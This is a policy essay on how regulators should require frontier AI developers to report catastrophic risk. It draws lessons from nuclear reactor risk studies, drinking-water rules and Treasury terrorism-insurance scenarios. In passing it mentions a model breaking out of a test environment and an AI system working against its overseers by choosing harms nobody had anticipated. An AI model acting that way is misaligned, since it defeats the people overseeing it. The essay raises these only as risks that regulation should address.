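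Operating experience could not confirm such a low figure. US plants of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. With 95% confidence, that record alone rules out only rates above about 1 in 67 per year. The estimate was about 300 times lower, so nearly all the support for it came from the model.

### The Lewis review

The study's reassuring tone drew criticism in Congress, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts with differing views on nuclear safety to review it. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) concluded that the method was sound but that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated". The group blamed sparse data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures.

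The reviewers could not tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low. The study team had made cautious assumptions, as regulators usually do, and had not counted operators' ability to improvise during an accident, both of which raised the estimate. Weak treatment of common-cause failures lowered it. The reviewers were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed. One of the seven reviewers, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the probability of a meltdown was much lower than the upper limit that experience alone could establish.

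The reviewers had trouble checking the work because the report was hard to follow. They found that the original team had sometimes ignored or evaded good criticisms. They also warned that the executive summary, by far the most widely read part, played down both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty.

Defenders of the study disputed parts of this verdict. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12, but it also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, which supports the reviewers' main complaint. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article named after the study's report number, cites an industry report's view that the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily by much.

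The NRC accepted the criticism. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the agency withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still wanted to use the method more widely. Staff could use the figures to compare designs or rank accidents, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

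### What the older rules had missed

Before the study, regulators gave designers a list of "credible" accidents that a plant had to survive. The most important was a sudden break in a large cooling pipe. Using fault trees and event trees, the study found that this accident contributed less to the risk than people had assumed, and less than small leaks, loss of all electric power or operators' mistakes.

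Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation still didn't reflect these findings. Six months later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, pumps failed and a relief valve stuck open. The control panel indicated the valve was closed, so operators didn't realise the reactor was losing water, and part of the core melted. It was a small loss-of-coolant accident made worse by human error, the type the study had singled out. The NRC did not issue a rule on total loss of power until 1988.

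This is good evidence that regulators learned something from the exercise, but not that they could trust the total. A ranking can be right even when the individual probabilities are far off, provided the errors are similar. If every estimate were ten times too low, small leaks would still rank above large ones. The accident is weak evidence about the total. The study's figure implied a less than 2% chance of a melt in the following three and a half years, even with 100 reactors running throughout, but one event is not enough to show that the figure was wrong. Bartel records that four decades later Robert Budnitz, one of the reviewers, thought the study's frequencies were "more or less right".

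### The 1986 safety goals

Three Mile Island renewed interest in how safe a reactor should be. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the agency's expert advisers proposed a trial set of limits in 1980. Each limit paired a level of risk that a plant should not exceed with a lower one that it should aim for. The NRC tried a revised set for two years from 1983 and barred staff from using it to license plants during the trial.

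The final goals of 1986 contain two numerical objectives. The risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person living within a mile of the plant, should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation, for people within ten miles, should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. At the accidental death rate given in the 1975 study, about 1 in 1,600 per year, the limit on prompt deaths would be roughly 1 in 1.6 million per year. The NRC left the trial goals' limit on core melts, 1 in 10,000 per year, out of the final objectives but later used it as a subsidiary guide.

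The NRC compares these objectives with the mean of the estimated risk. Its staff later explained that this accounts for uncertainty implicitly, since a long upper tail raises the mean (NRC, 1999). But under the 1986 policy, using the mean did not remove the need to measure and understand the uncertainty. Staff also had to balance the calculations with engineering arguments and keep several layers of protection in case one failed.

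The goals did not replace the existing safety rules and could not be the only basis for a licence. In 1987 the advisers recommended using them to judge whether the regulations were adequate, not whether a particular plant was safe enough. They also wanted the rules to include margins for errors in the risk estimates. In the best-known example of numerical risk limits in US regulation, the number is therefore much less binding than in the emissions test for transport plans, where a single total decides the result.

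### Does frontier AI meet the conditions for discipline?

These cases suggest that a required number works best when outcomes are frequent enough to check, assessors know most of the ways things can fail, independent reviewers can follow the calculation, and assessors lose more than they gain from a wrong figure. Banks had plenty of trading outcomes to check, but the penalty for wrong figures was too weak. Reactor assessors had few accidents to count, but they understood the machine fairly well and their work received a strong review. Transport planners could have compared old forecasts with later traffic, but no rule required it, and a margin as thin as Sacramento's 0.04 tons a day counted as a pass.

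Catastrophes from frontier AI are too rare for anyone to check an estimate of their probability in time. Suppose a developer reports a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 for each of its models and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. If it runs five models for ten years, there is a 95% chance that no catastrophe occurs and the estimate appears right. If a bank understated a 1% risk tenfold, the error would become clear within months.

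Some AI harms happen far more often than catastrophes, so regulators could compare a forecast of losses from ransomware or fraud with later reports, although they would still have to work out how much AI had contributed. They could also count incidents that did little damage, as nuclear engineers counted pump failures. But those engineers knew how a failed pump could lead to a core melt, whereas researchers have no comparably tested account of how a model that breaks out of a test environment could cause a catastrophe.

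Reactor engineers also had fewer dangers to assess. The 1975 study argued that a large release of radioactivity could happen only if the fuel melted, so the team could work backwards from that event. Even then, the reviewers thought it had underestimated the risks from fires and earthquakes. Frontier AI has no single event like this to work backwards from, because the feared harms would come about in very different ways. Developers also replace their models every few months, while a reactor runs for decades with much the same design.

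Independent review is the condition that policy could improve fastest. It already happens occasionally, as when METR concluded that Anthropic had understated how much its research was speeding up. The reactor review was more open, because the study was public and a draft had drawn about 90 letters of comment. That review still took seven specialists a year, and they complained that they could hardly follow the calculations. Reviewing AI companies would be harder if they withheld evidence for security or commercial reasons, even if the reviewers were excellent.

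Penalties are currently weak. The state laws on frontier AI protect reasonable, honest mistakes, so a developer that chose a convenient but defensible method would probably avoid a penalty. Bank regulators raise the multiplier after too many exceptions without having to prove bad faith. This works because the exceptions occur while the bank is still in business. If a regulator waited for a catastrophe to reveal a bad AI estimate, there might be no company left to fine, and a fine would not repair the damage.

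The banking evidence also suggests that AI estimates would be least trustworthy when a company urgently needs revenue or is about to fall behind a rival, because it then gains most from releasing a model quickly. Such a company is in much the same position as a bank that is short of capital, except that no daily count of losses would reveal that it had understated its risk.

### The nuclear and aviation analogies

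Supporters of numerical limits for AI often point to nuclear power and to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. At the AI Action Summit in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together people from AI companies and from both industries to discuss whether AI could have similar limits. Some participants objected that frontier AI's risks are hard to estimate because the technology is new, changes constantly, has few past incidents to learn from, and serves so many purposes. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when discussion of limits began there.

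Nuclear safety experts proposed numerical limits before the industry had enough experience to confirm them. In 1967, Frank Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed a limit based on the frequency and size of radioactive releases. In 1973, US regulatory staff suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. These proposals encouraged engineers to think about how they might meet such a limit. An AI limit could similarly push companies to collect data and build better risk models.

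But developing a credible way to measure the risk took much longer than proposing a limit. US regulators had no method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until 1975, eight years after Farmer's proposal, and three years later the reviewers found that the first attempt had greatly understated its uncertainty. Regulators took another eight years to set the final goals. If AI regulation followed the same path, regulators would spend the early years using risk models to find neglected dangers, and would not yet use a total risk estimate to decide whether a company could release an AI model.

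The aviation figure depends on calculation too. Suppose one type of aircraft flies 10 million hours a year. At a rate of one in a billion per flight hour, a particular catastrophic failure would occur about once a century, so nobody could confirm the rate by counting crashes. Manufacturers can still run engines and parts until they break, and aircraft of the same type are nearly identical. AI developers have one advantage, which is that they can run millions of test conversations cheaply. They can estimate how often a safeguard fails in those tests, but not how often someone will find an attack the tests left out.

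Both analogies are weakest for deliberate attacks. The NRC's 1983 safety goals excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because the agency saw no basis for measuring those risks, and it relied on other precautions to keep them low. The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois explicitly cover help with biological and other weapons, where the danger depends mainly on people who intend to cause harm.

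## What format should a frontier AI rule ask for?

Legislators who want AI developers to report catastrophic risk can ask for more than a single probability or a word such as "low". They could require a range of probabilities, a description of the worst credible case, a test result with a safety margin, or an estimate of the damage from an attack the regulator describes. Each format would give the regulator different information about the same model.

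The table shows this for the assessor in the earlier example, whose estimate of the yearly probability of a catastrophe has a median of 1 in 10,000 and a 90% interval from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The ceiling is 2 in 10,000. The last three rows use further invented figures: one in a hundred such catastrophes would kill a million people, the model scores 50% on a hacking test, and the attack the regulator describes would cost $50 billion.

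| Format | What the developer reports | What the regulator still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate against a ceiling | 1 in 10,000, which passes | How likely the true value is to exceed the ceiling |
| Central estimate with bounds | 1 in 10,000, with bounds of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 | Whether the doubt should count for or against release |
| Worst credible case with its probability | An attack that kills a million people, at about 1 in a million per year | The risk from smaller, more likely attacks |
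| Capability tier with a safety margin | A score of 50% against a tier of 60% | How likely any harm is |
| Loss in the regulator's scenario | $50 billion if the attack happens | How likely the attack is, and what other attacks could do |

### A point estimate against a ceiling

A point estimate is the easiest format to enforce, since anyone can compare one number with another. In the example, the developer reports the median and passes, even though its own assessor thinks there is about a 31% chance that the true probability is above the ceiling. A regulator that approved ten models on estimates like this one should expect about three of them to be above the ceiling.

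The developer can lower the figure by redefining the event, choosing a lower percentile or collecting less data. Outsiders can't detect this unless they also receive the calculation. A sound estimate takes much more work than reporting a number, and a regulator that receives only the result can't tell how much work went into it. A law could at least specify the mean, which doesn't meet the limit in this example, but the mean still wouldn't show how weak the evidence was.

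### Upper and lower bounds in drinking water law

Congress wrote a fuller format into the Safe Drinking Water Act in 1996. When EPA limits a contaminant in tap water, the U.S. Code requires it to publish, as far as practicable:

1. the population that each estimate of health effects covers;
2. the expected risk, or a central estimate of it, for that population;
3. each appropriate upper and lower bound;
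4. each significant uncertainty, and the studies that would help to resolve it;
5. the relevant peer-reviewed studies, including those that fail to support the estimate, and how EPA reconciled conflicting results.

The duty to name studies that would resolve an uncertainty could be especially useful for AI. For example, a developer might have to write that its range for biological risk is wide mainly because nobody has measured how much the model helps a novice in a real laboratory. The regulator could then ask for a trial to measure this.

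The drinking water estimates inform EPA's choice of limit, but no single estimate produces an automatic pass or failure. An AI rule with a ceiling would need to specify how the range affects the decision. If it allowed release only when the chance of exceeding the ceiling was 10% or less, the model in the example would fail. The developer could make the model safer until the median fell to about 1 in 30,000, with the same relative uncertainty. It could instead gather better evidence. If the median stayed at 1 in 10,000 but the 95th percentile fell from 10 in 10,000 to about 2.4 in 10,000, the model would pass. A test based on the median alone would not give the developer this reason to reduce its uncertainty.

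However, this rule would also reward a developer that claimed to know more than it did. A developer can narrow its range through research, but it can also do so for less money by leaving a source of error out of the calculation. The reviewers of the first reactor study found its error bounds much too narrow, even though no licence depended on them. For common harms such as fraud, regulators could compare past ranges with actual losses, but they would need expert reviewers to judge a range for a catastrophe.

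An agency or company can also publish a range where few people will see it. The National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) found that EPA sometimes did many uncertainty analyses but often put them in appendices, and its summaries did not always include the ranges. A rule could prevent this by requiring the bounds wherever the central estimate appears.

The calculation takes little extra work once an assessor has a full distribution, but the wider duties can slow a regulator down. *Regulating Contaminants Under the Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA)* (Humphreys, 2024) describes proposals to speed up regulation by removing requirements such as the use of peer-reviewed science. Opponents reply that communities might then pay more without a matching gain in health. The water industry's association, AWWA, praised the 1996 amendments as the benchmark for the quality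 of data behind federal rules. Its members pay to meet new limits, so they have an interest in demanding thorough analysis first.

A demanding format delays protection at EPA, because the agency has to finish its analysis before it can protect anyone. If AI developers had to file their estimates before release, the same format would delay the product instead.

### Would a range let officials avoid a decision?

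The economist Charles Manski has made the best-known case against unsupported single numbers. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), he criticizes exact predictions that rest on weak data and assumptions, which he calls "incredible certitude." His main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates how proposed laws would affect the federal budget. In March 2017, it predicted that a health care bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. The office acknowledged that the figure was uncertain and said it had aimed for the middle of the possible outcomes, but it gave no range. Manski proposes that it publish a low and a high figure, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles.

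He mostly argues that officials who treat a prediction as the truth have no reason to gather more information or to spread the risk between several options. An AI regulator that took an estimate of 1 in 10,000 as fact would see no point in another month of testing, or in releasing the model to a few vetted customers first. If the regulator knew there was a 31% chance that the risk was over the ceiling, both might look worthwhile.

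One excuse for false precision that Manski considers is that people can't cope with uncertainty. He answers that clinical intolerance of uncertainty is rare, because the anxiety disorder that includes it affects at most about 7% of people during their lives. That answer is weak, since an official without the disorder can still misuse a range. His better evidence comes from surveys in which ordinary people give sensible probabilities for events in their own lives.

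A more serious objection is that a range gives officials an excuse for any decision, including delay. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*, which favours candour from experts, warns that decision-makers may show "exaggerated hesitancy" to avoid responsibility. The range in the example extends well above and below the ceiling, so an official could cite the lower bound to approve the model, the upper bound to block it, or the gap between them to order another study. A single number would make delay harder.

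But a single number can also leave officials open to blame. Resources for the Future's *Not a Sure Thing* notes that point estimates give a false sense of security, and that after a policy fails, people may check whether the agency's analysis predicted that it might. An official who approved a model on the median alone would have to explain why nobody mentioned the 31%.

Even Manski accepts the use of single numbers to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states. The Census Bureau has to supply one population figure for each state, although every count contains errors. The government needs an agreed figure to divide the seats, but nobody has to pretend it is exact. Deciding whether to release a model is similar. The law can specify in advance which figure to base the decision on, and still require the developer to publish the range and explain its limits.

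The law also needs a deadline for the regulator's decision and a default outcome if the deadline passes. This is because an official who keeps asking for studies blocks a model if the developer needs approval, but lets it through if the developer may go ahead unless the regulator objects.

### The worst credible case and its probability

A range of probabilities can still leave out how bad the event would be. The state AI laws count any incident with more than 50 deaths as a catastrophe, so a ceiling on the probability of such an incident would be the same whether it killed 51 people or a million. If every catastrophe in the example killed 51 people, the mean estimate would imply about 0.014 deaths a year. If one in a hundred killed a million, the probability of a catastrophe would be the same, but those catastrophes alone would add about 2.7 deaths a year, roughly 200 times as many.

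A worst-case requirement would reveal the difference. It could combine the 1978 environmental rule's duty to indicate probability with the 1986 rule's exclusion of pure conjecture. The developer would describe how the attack could kill a million people, cite the evidence that it was possible, and put its probability at about 1 in a million per year, with a range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. That range assumes the developer is sure of the one-in-a-hundred share. It probably wouldn't be, so the range would be wider.

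This format does not show the total risk, and smaller disasters may add up to more harm than the largest one. A developer could also choose a mild worst case, as the Bureau of Land Management did when it assumed that its herbicides had a safe dose. Independent scientists can challenge such assumptions. The main burdens would probably be the time these scientists spend and lawsuits over what counts as credible. A detailed account of a biological attack could also help attackers, so reviewers would have to examine some cases in private.

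### A capability tier with a safety margin

A developer knows much more about its model's test scores than about the probability of a disaster. The EU Code therefore relies on capability tiers and safety margins. In the example, the model is ten percentage points below its tier.

If the test has 100 independent tasks, a model with a true success rate of 60% would score 50% or less only about 3% of the time. The margin therefore protects well against an unlucky sample, but much less well against evaluators using poor tools or allowing too few attempts.

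A tier also hides the link between ability and harm. Even if the assessor believed that a model with this score had a 31% chance of exceeding the risk ceiling, the regulator would see only that the model was below the tier. Developers can exploit the format by choosing an easy test, setting the tier high or making little effort to bring out the model's abilities. But outside evaluators can rerun the test, unlike a catastrophe, and repeating it for each new model is fairly cheap. Capability tiers are therefore a practical way to decide which models need a fuller risk assessment, though a low score on a poor test could still let a dangerous model avoid that assessment.

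### A terrorist attack written by the Treasury

US terrorism insurance uses another approach, in which the government writes a scenario and insurers estimate their losses from it. After the September 11 attacks, Congress created a programme that pays part of insurers' losses from a large terrorist attack. Most statistics on this insurance came from private surveys until Congress required the Treasury to collect data, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains that insurers usually predict losses from past claims, but there have been too few large terrorist attacks for that. Since 2017 the Treasury has therefore asked larger insurers to estimate their losses from an invented attack, and it writes a new one every year.

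The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack in which terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo jet over Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, and simultaneously use malware to shut down a large cloud provider across the United States. The Treasury specifies the coordinates, how much damage buildings suffer at different distances, and how quickly cloud services return, with the last quarter restored after seven days. It asks insurers to calculate what they would owe under the policies they have sold, but not to estimate how likely the attack is.

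The reported losses total about $14.6 billion, of which the federal government would initially pay about $4.8 billion. The previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, produced only about $1.5 billion in losses. Nearly 90% of the Ashburn losses come from the cyberattack. The property damage and workers' injuries alone would cost about $1.6 billion, so adding the cyberattack accounts for most of the difference between the two years. A regulator that wanted a more reassuring or alarming total could get it by changing the severity of the attack.

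The total is also hard to interpret as the cost of a single attack. The Treasury tells each insurer to assume an attack on the large cloud provider whose failure would cause that insurer the greatest loss. Insurers may therefore have chosen different providers, which would make the total higher than the losses from an attack on any one of them. But the total also leaves out small insurers and liability claims, which by one estimate made up 12% of the losses from September 11. Each insurer's own answer is more useful than the total because it shows whether that company could survive the attack.

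The format prevents a company from choosing a convenient worst case, and it makes answers from the same year comparable. Insurers could still be too optimistic about, for example, how many customers have good backups, but officials can compare their answers and ask about outliers. Companies need only about 90 hours to complete the entire form, including the scenario.

The Federal Insurance Office studies likelihood separately, with a model that simulates thousands of cyberattacks. For an attack on an email provider, the office estimated that 23 small insurers would lose an average of $20.5 million a year. The loss they would expect to exceed only once in 1,000 years was more than $1.7 billion, over 80 times as much. The office published both figures, so readers can see the average loss as well as the extreme one.

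An AI developer would find it harder than an insurer to calculate the loss. An insurer can look up every policy it has sold near Ashburn, but a developer has no list of the people and property that its model could harm. A regulator could instead ask the developer how far an attacker could get with its model, whether its monitoring would detect the attempt, and how quickly it could cut off access. Insurers or public health experts could then estimate the damage.

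### Separating scenario writers from underwriters

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a similar division of work for AI. They begin with an earlier Treasury scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive material across Atlanta. They worry that risk analysts rely too much on past disasters and so miss harms that nobody has yet imagined.

Under one proposal, an agency writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe. The agency could be a government body, an insurer or a non-profit. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to make a nerve agent and spreads it in New York subway cars that carry 5,000 people. Experienced underwriters, who price risks for insurers, then estimate how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. The agency combines their answers with evidence from real events, publishes the result and writes another story.

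The Treasury already writes the scenario and leaves the loss estimates to insurers. Carpenter and colleagues add an estimate of its probability. They want the writers to be imaginative and the underwriters to be sceptical, which is easier if the two are different people. A detailed scenario can also show where someone could have stopped the attack, for example by monitoring requests to the AI model or the laboratories that could make the nerve agent.

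In their mathematical model, the expected yearly loss from each type of catastrophe is its frequency multiplied by its average cost. With the mean probability from the running example, a $50 billion attack adds about $13 million a year. Suppose an analyst who doesn't use scenarios has a 20% chance of thinking of this attack. On average, that analyst would count about $2.7 million and miss the other $10.7 million. In general, the average amount missed is (1 − π)λξ, where π is the chance of thinking of the event, λ is its frequency and ξ is its average cost.

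This calculation measures the error against the underwriters' own estimate, not the true expected loss. If the underwriters had put the frequency ten times too high, the true expected loss would be only $1.3 million, and the analyst who counted $2.7 million would be much closer than the underwriters. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated damage, but they assume that these average out to zero. Insurers have some basis for that assumption when they price common accidents, but nobody knows whether it holds for AI catastrophes that have never happened.

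The benefit of separation also depends on the assumption that underwriters get better at correcting exaggerated stories as the imagined disaster gets larger. The paper acknowledges that if the underwriters share the writers' fears, the process could produce an inflated estimate that leads a regulator to prohibit or delay AI. The paper also treats catastrophes as independent, although a new type of cyberattack is often followed by similar attacks, and damage to a power grid can spread to banks and transport.

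Adding detail to a scenario makes the damage easier to estimate, but it also lowers the probability. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI-assisted nerve agent attack on public transport is 1 in 1,000, divided equally among 20 cities, including New York. The chance of an attack in New York is then 1 in 20,000, and the chance of one there on a particular date is about 1 in 7 million. The agency would have to tell underwriters which class of attacks the scenario represents. Otherwise, they could honestly report a tiny probability that was a poor measure of the danger.

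Publishing the scenarios is also risky, because terrorists could learn from them. Carpenter and colleagues add that an AI system working against its overseers might choose a harm nobody had written about. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret, which would make outside review harder.

There is still a good case for separating the two jobs, because separation prevents the developer from choosing its own worst case. The mathematics does not show that the resulting probabilities would be accurate enough to enforce a ceiling. Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether the process is useful is to try it. A regulator could run it for a few years without using the results to block any model, much as the NRC tested its safety goals before adopting them.

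### What the drafter has to decide

A law could combine several of these formats. Capability tests could determine which models need a full assessment, the regulator could write the scenarios, and the developer could report a central estimate with bounds. The drafters would still have to make seven choices, and the developer or a court would make any they left open.

1. The event needs a definition that covers the type and size of harm, and whether the estimate applies to one model or to all of a company's models. If the estimate covers only the increase in risk due to AI, the law must also fix the baseline.
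2. The period should suit the harm, and a year may be too short for a biological weapon.
3. The statistic could be the mean, the median or a percentile.
4. The confidence level determines how sure the regulator must be that the true value is under the ceiling. The assessor in the example is 69% confident, so the model would pass if the law required two-thirds and fail if it required 90%.
5. A remoteness limit tells the developer which disasters it may leave out. As in the 1986 environmental rule, the test could be credible scientific evidence.
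6. The reviewer needs access to the full calculation and the evidence behind it, and should not depend on the developer for future work. The law should also say what the public will see.
7. The consequence could be publication, more testing, stronger safeguards or a ban on release.

The consequences a rule attaches to an estimate affect how honestly developers will make it. A single cut-off would tempt them to look for small reductions in the estimate, as it did transport planners. Duties that increase in steps would reduce that temptation. A regulator might require more testing when the chance of exceeding the ceiling is above 10%, restrict access above 25% and block release above 50%. The model in the example, with a 31% chance, could then be released to vetted customers while the developer gathered better evidence.
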